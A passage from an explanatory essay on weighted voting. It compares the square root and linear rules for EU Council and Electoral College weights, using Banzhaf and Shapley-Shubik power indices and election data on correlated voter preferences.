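| Malta | 0.12% | 0.73% | 1.74% | 0.83% |

By Penrose's rule, the current system gives too much power to the largest and smallest members and too little to those in the middle, because the population test favours large countries and the count of member states favours small ones. By the linear Shapley rule, Germany has almost exactly the power it should, most other large members have somewhat less than they should, and Malta's share of power is seven times its share of the population.

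The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can differ much more than they do in a single weighted vote with many members. If France and Germany always voted together, the pair would have 18% of the power by the Banzhaf index and 41% by the Shapley-Shubik index. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, the group would rank above Germany on the Banzhaf index and below it on the Shapley-Shubik index.

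Kovács and colleagues then add six Western Balkan countries, which would increase the EU's population by only 3.9%. The largest members would lose the most power, but the smallest would gain some, even though their share of both the population and the headcount would fall. Rounding is part of the reason. The headcount test now requires 15 of 27 members (55.6%), but it would require 19 of 33 (57.6%), which would make the test harder to pass and each small member's vote more valuable.

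If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, the requirement would be 20 of 36 members, again 55.6%, and every current member would have less power than now. Ukraine, with 8.0% of the population, would have 5.4% of the power by the Banzhaf index and 6.8% by the Shapley-Shubik index, more than any member except Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Germany's population share would fall to 16.4%, and its power to 10.1% by the Banzhaf index and 15.6% by the Shapley-Shubik index.

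## Are preferences correlated in fact, and should a constitution take account of it?

The square root results assume that voters decide independently, and election returns can test this. If they do, the percentage margin should shrink as the electorate grows, and large elections should nearly always be extremely close.

### How close large elections are

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on the US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, with each state in each year as one observation. They fitted a curve in which the percentage margin is proportional to a power of the number of voters. An exponent of −0.5 would support independence, and 0 would mean that the margin does not depend on the number of voters. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03.

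The states in these data have between about 60,000 and 10 million voters. If voters' preferences were independent, the percentage margin in the largest states should be about 13 times smaller than in the smallest. On the fitted curve it is little more than two times smaller. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, fitted a second curve to the same data that is almost indistinguishable from the first. It gives an expected margin of about 22 percentage points for 60,000 voters, 17 for one million and 11 for ten million. With independent preferences, the expected margin for one million voters would be 0.08 points.

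The 2004 paper repeats the test for both chambers of US state legislatures (1984–90), the US House (1896–1992), the US Senate (1988–96) and national elections in Europe (1950–98). It compares the two leading parties and leaves out contests in which the loser got less than 10% of the vote. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and −0.1 is a fair summary.

If percentage margins fall like n^(−0.1) as the number of voters n grows, the chance that one vote is decisive falls like n^(−0.9). This is much closer to the 1/n rate for voters who share a mood than to the 1/√n rate for independent voters. The margin in votes grows like n^0.9, and this margin determines the weights when the aim is majority agreement or total welfare.

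Researchers have to infer the chance of a tie from close results because ties almost never happen. Of about 20,000 contested US House elections over a century, none ended in a tie and about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. Recounts and lawsuits, like those in Florida in 2000, replace the exact threshold at one half with a narrow range in which each additional vote slightly raises the chance of winning. Gelman and colleagues show that the probability that a vote is decisive stays the same.

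### Which swings matter

To find out why elections in large states are not closer, Gelman and colleagues took presidential results by congressional district and shifted them so that each year's national vote was even. They then randomly grouped the 435 districts into artificial "states" of the real sizes. The exponent for these states was −0.494, very close to the −0.5 that independence predicts. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it were 38 unrelated Vermonts, its percentage margin would vary about 1/6.2 as much as Vermont's. Unlike the real states, the artificial ones follow this pattern.

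The voters of a congressional district are far from independent, and the reshuffling leaves each district intact. The artificial states therefore resemble Barberà and Jackson's constituencies made up of blocks of fixed size, and they follow the square root rule for the same reason. To produce the linear rule, similarity has to extend across the whole constituency, not just among neighbours.

The reshuffling removes state, regional and national swings at once, although they affect the best weights differently. State swings lead to the linear rule, whereas a national swing moves all constituencies together, which in Kirsch and Toth's model adds a constant to every weight. The 2002 paper has the figures needed to separate them, because it simulates the 2000 election using random swings with standard deviations of 6 percentage points for the nation, 2 for a region, 4 for a state and 9 for a congressional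 district. Gelman and colleagues estimated these from changes between elections.

Without the national swing, the result in a state with one district has a standard deviation of about 10 points. In a state with 52 districts, as California had, the district swings mostly average out but the state and regional swings remain, and the standard deviation is 4.6 points. Over this range the standard deviation falls roughly like n^(−0.2), where n is the number of districts, which corresponds to weights proportional to population to the power 0.8. The state and regional swings are enough to bring the US closer to the linear rule than to the square root rule. Since the figures measure changes between elections, this result doesn't depend on some states always leaning the same way.

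One would expect exponents between 0 and −0.5 if people share influences at many levels, from the neighbourhood to the region. In one model in the 2002 paper, voters are the leaves of a tree. Each branching point leans towards yes or no, and each branch below it usually leans the same way but sometimes switches. With two branches at each point and a 5% chance of switching, percentage margins fall at about the same rate as in the presidential elections. The model is only an illustration, since it cannot also reproduce the size of the margins.

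All of these data come from elections of parties and candidates, whereas a council votes on budgets and regulations. The European elections are the most relevant to the EU Council, because its ministers belong to the governments that such elections produce. But where many parties compete, the gap between the two largest is a crude guide to how evenly a country would divide on a particular proposal. The returns show that citizens don't choose their governments independently, but not how strongly the citizens of one country agree on, say, fishing quotas.

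### From the data to the weights

Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair, although their data favour population to the power 0.9. Penrose wrote that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. The 0.9 power would give it 63 times as many, and linear weights 100 times. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power because it lacks the "Platonic appeal" of the square root and linear rules, and because the linear rule is close to it and easier to explain.

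They also reject equalising voters' influence in a given election. In 2000 the vote was close in New Mexico and lopsided in Massachusetts, so New Mexico's voters had far more influence. Equalising it would have meant moving electoral votes from New Mexico to Massachusetts, then revising both states' totals whenever opinion shifted. Their proposal uses only the general relationship between a state's size and the closeness of its elections.

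### The case for ignoring correlation

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, defend independence as a principle for designing rules. They define a priori voting power as the part of a member's power that comes from the decision rule alone. By giving France and Italy equal weights, the designers of the EU Council's rules made the two countries as equal as the rules could make them. They did not intend to make them equally influential in practice, and could not have done so, just as equality before the law doesn't make citizens equally successful. In *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover attribute much of the hostility to their theory to a confusion between this formal power and actual power.

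On this view, a designer must disregard what voters want and which of them have affinities with one another. Felsenthal and Machover therefore treat every division of the voters into a yes camp and a no camp as equally likely, which is equivalent to each voter tossing a fair coin independently. They apply the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think any of them more likely.

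They are answering a criticism from Max Albert, who had asked why one shouldn't instead treat every total of yes votes as equally likely. They reply with an example of 20 voters, who can all vote yes in only one way but can split ten to ten in 184,756 ways. They argue that somebody who knew nothing about the voters and had to bet would not give the two results the same odds.

The bet is less persuasive for an electorate, because if every way of dividing a million voters into yes and no were equally likely, almost every proposal would split them nearly evenly.

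Felsenthal and Machover consider the principle of maximum entropy the modern successor to the principle of insufficient reason. Maximum entropy picks the most spread-out probability distribution consistent with the available information. If the only information is that every vote is equally likely to be yes or no, the votes are independent coin tosses. But if the typical squared margin is also known, the result is the Curie-Weiss model, in which voters are correlated. The principle therefore doesn't require independence, and it leaves open what information a designer may use, which is the point in dispute.

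### Identical prospects without independence

Behind a veil of ignorance all voters have the same prospects, but Maaser and Napel point out that their preferences may still be correlated. Two voters whom the designer can't tell apart may each favour half of all proposals, yet agree with each other 60% of the time. Maaser and Napel regard independence as an especially compelling benchmark, but think a designer may need to acknowledge the reasons for the boundaries between constituencies even behind the veil.

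Gelman and colleagues make the same distinction in reply to Dennis Leech, who argued that all combinations of votes should be treated as equally likely because every voter has the right to choose. But voters can be treated equally without assuming that all combinations of their votes are equally likely.

They accept that a constitution should ignore the politics of the day. Nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for their distance from the political centre. But they think a general rule should be right on average in the real world, and they found the same relationship between size and closeness in every electoral system they examined.

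If a constitution takes account of correlation, it is hard to say where it should stop. The same kind of evidence might show that opinion is more uniform in some countries than in others, and several of the models would then give the more uniform countries extra weight. The linear rule allows for correlation but assumes that it is equally strong everywhere. One reason to stop there is that this assumption treats all countries alike, whereas assuming that Danes agree more than Belgians would not. Kurz and colleagues leave the question to practical philosophy. They would ignore evidence that some constituencies are more conservative or religious than others, and they allow that there could be normative reasons to assume independence even where it is implausible.

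### A designer who is unsure

Not knowing whether voters are correlated is different from knowing that they are independent. Suppose a designer thinks that the mild mood of the earlier sections, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, may or may not exist, and that voters are independent if it doesn't. For constituencies of 25 million and one million, the best ratios are:

| Probability of the mood | Weight ratio for the smallest majority deficit | Power ratio for equal influence |
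|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 18.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 24.9 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 25 | 14.9 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 |

The weights that give the smallest deficit depend on the average margin. Among one million people, that margin is about 16,000 votes when a shared mood correlates their preferences and 800 when it doesn't, so even a small chance of correlation moves the weights most of the way to the linear rule. The weights that give equal influence depend on the average chance of a tie, which is one in 25,100 with the mood and one in 1,253 without it, so even a small chance of independence keeps the power ratio near the square root rule.

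The last column supports Penrose's rule only if the designer still thinks independence has a serious chance of being true. Independence is unlikely to hold in national elections, where the expected margin in a state with a million voters is 17 points, compared with 0.08 under independence.

### Redrawing the boundaries

Kurz and colleagues offer a different argument against independence. If voters were interchangeable, nobody should object to moving the boundaries until all constituencies had the same population and one vote each. Maaser and Napel add that the union could become a single constituency.

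In the example union, redrawing would produce five constituencies of 11 million. Every voter would then have exactly the same influence, which square root weights don't achieve with the old boundaries. If voters are independent, as the square root rule assumes, the mean majority deficit would also fall from 515 votes to 478. A designer who could move boundaries would therefore do better to redraw them than to use square root weights.

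Unions with members of unequal size refuse to redraw internal borders to equalise populations, which suggests that the people inside a border have something in common. But what they share need not affect their votes on the council's proposals. Luxembourg would resist a merger with its neighbours because of its laws, languages and independence, even if its citizens' opinions on emission limits were as varied as those elsewhere. In *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, Kurz and colleagues concede that many decisions may concern issues on which every country has the same range of opinion, such as the choice between markets and government. They nevertheless call the independence assumption more "knife-edge" than correlation.

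Kurz and colleagues suggest elsewhere that independence may be most appropriate for a federal state whose citizens move around a great deal, like the US, and less so for a union of nations with their own histories and languages. American election returns count against the first half of this suggestion, because the margins of US states are far from the square root pattern. Mobility can also make constituencies more uniform, because people who can move easily can choose to live among others who want the same policies. The economist Charles Tiebout described this process in 1956, and Kurz and colleagues list it as a possible source of similarity. The second half of the suggestion is more plausible. The European elections in the 2004 paper fit it, but election results measure support for parties and don't compare opinion across borders.

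### European rules, old and new

The EU Council's former voting weights were close to the square root rule, but commitment to Penrose's theory was not the reason. According to Kurz and colleagues, politicians have invoked his rule when it suited their interests.

The former system's main problem was the quota. Kovács and colleagues recall that in 2001 Felsenthal and Machover judged the Nice Treaty's rules fair because each voter had about the same power. But they also judged the rules so demanding that they would essentially paralyse decisions. In their reply to Albert, Felsenthal and Machover say this proves that an a priori theory can make a testable prediction, since they expected the enlarged Council to get bogged down unless the quota fell considerably.

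In 2007, during the negotiations on the Lisbon Treaty, Poland's president and prime minister pressed for square root weights, essentially the Jagiellonian Compromise. The other governments kept the double majority of states and population but postponed it until 2014. Members could still invoke the Nice rules until March 2017.

Germany now has 2.3 times Poland's population but would have 1.5 times its power under a square root rule, so Poland has an interest in that rule. The table compares the present rule with the square root rule, the linear rule and a rule based on the 0.9 power of population, which the election data suggest. The last two columns use the power indices that Kovács and colleagues calculated.

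| Members compared | Square root | Population to the power 0.9 | Linear | Present rule, Banzhaf | Present rule, Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Germany and Romania | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Slovenia and Malta | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Among the larger members, measured by the Banzhaf index, power under the present rule rises with population at a rate between those of the square root and linear rules. Measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, it rises slightly faster than under the linear rule. Among the smallest members, power rises much more slowly than under a square root rule, because nearly all of it comes from the test that counts states. The extra condition that a blocking minority needs four members hardly matters, because only 19 combinations of 24 countries pass the states test but have less than 65% of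 the population.

A compromise between linear and equal votes is not the same as a square root rule, even though both help small members relative to their population. László Kóczy found in 2012 that the Lisbon reform hurt medium-sized countries, particularly those with declining populations. Kirsch and Toth's model with union-wide moods could justify a mixture of linear and equal votes, since its best weights are also a constant plus a multiple of population. But the actual mixture came from bargaining rather than an estimate of how strong those moods are.

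### The Electoral College

In the figures that Kurz and colleagues cite, California has about 60 times Wyoming's population and 17 times its electoral votes. Whether this favours Californians or Wyomingites depends on how the chance of a tie within a state changes with its population. If that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of population, as Banzhaf assumed, a Californian has roughly 2.2 times a Wyomingite's influence. If it is inversely proportional to the 0.9 power of population, a Wyomingite has roughly 2.3 times a Californian's.

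Estimates based on forecasts for the presidential elections from 1952 to 1992 show a weaker pattern, in which a voter's chance of being decisive hardly varied with the size of the state. Voters in the very smallest states had a slight advantage because every state gets two extra electoral votes. The estimates account for how close each state and the nation were likely to be, and leave out 1968, when a third party won some states. In any single election, a voter's chance depended far more on how close the state was than on its size.

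Both unions base their weights on residents, including children and non-citizens who cannot vote. Each voter in a place with low turnout therefore has more influence. If the chance of a tie is proportional to 1/n, halving the number of voters doubles the influence of those who remain. Gelman and colleagues accept this because the voters represent everyone who lives there. In *Evenwel v. Abbott*, a case about state legislative districts, the US Supreme Court considered registered or eligible voters as alternatives to residents.

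### Current reforms

Neither union's current debate is mainly about choosing between the square root and linear rules. In the US, the National Popular Vote compact would bypass the weights. If voters' preferences are independent, a popular vote gives citizens the highest average chance of being decisive. Katz, Gelman and Gary King used simulations based on actual presidential results to compare the popular vote with the Electoral College and with a system that awards one vote per congressional district. They found that the choice of system made little difference to that average chance in any given election. The case for the compact therefore rests more on preventing the popular vote's loser from winning than on giving voters more influence.

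In the EU, the pressure for change comes from enlargement, but the double majority adapts without new negotiations over weights because new members are added to both the population total and the number of members. Kovács and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper that expects the large and founding members to keep their ability to block decisions after an enlargement to the Western Balkans, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. They also cite a 2025 study by Petróczy and László Csató of the two thresholds, 55% of members and 65% of the population. Voting power is highly sensitive to these thresholds, but suitable changes would make it easier for the Council to pass proposals while leaving the distribution of power almost unchanged.
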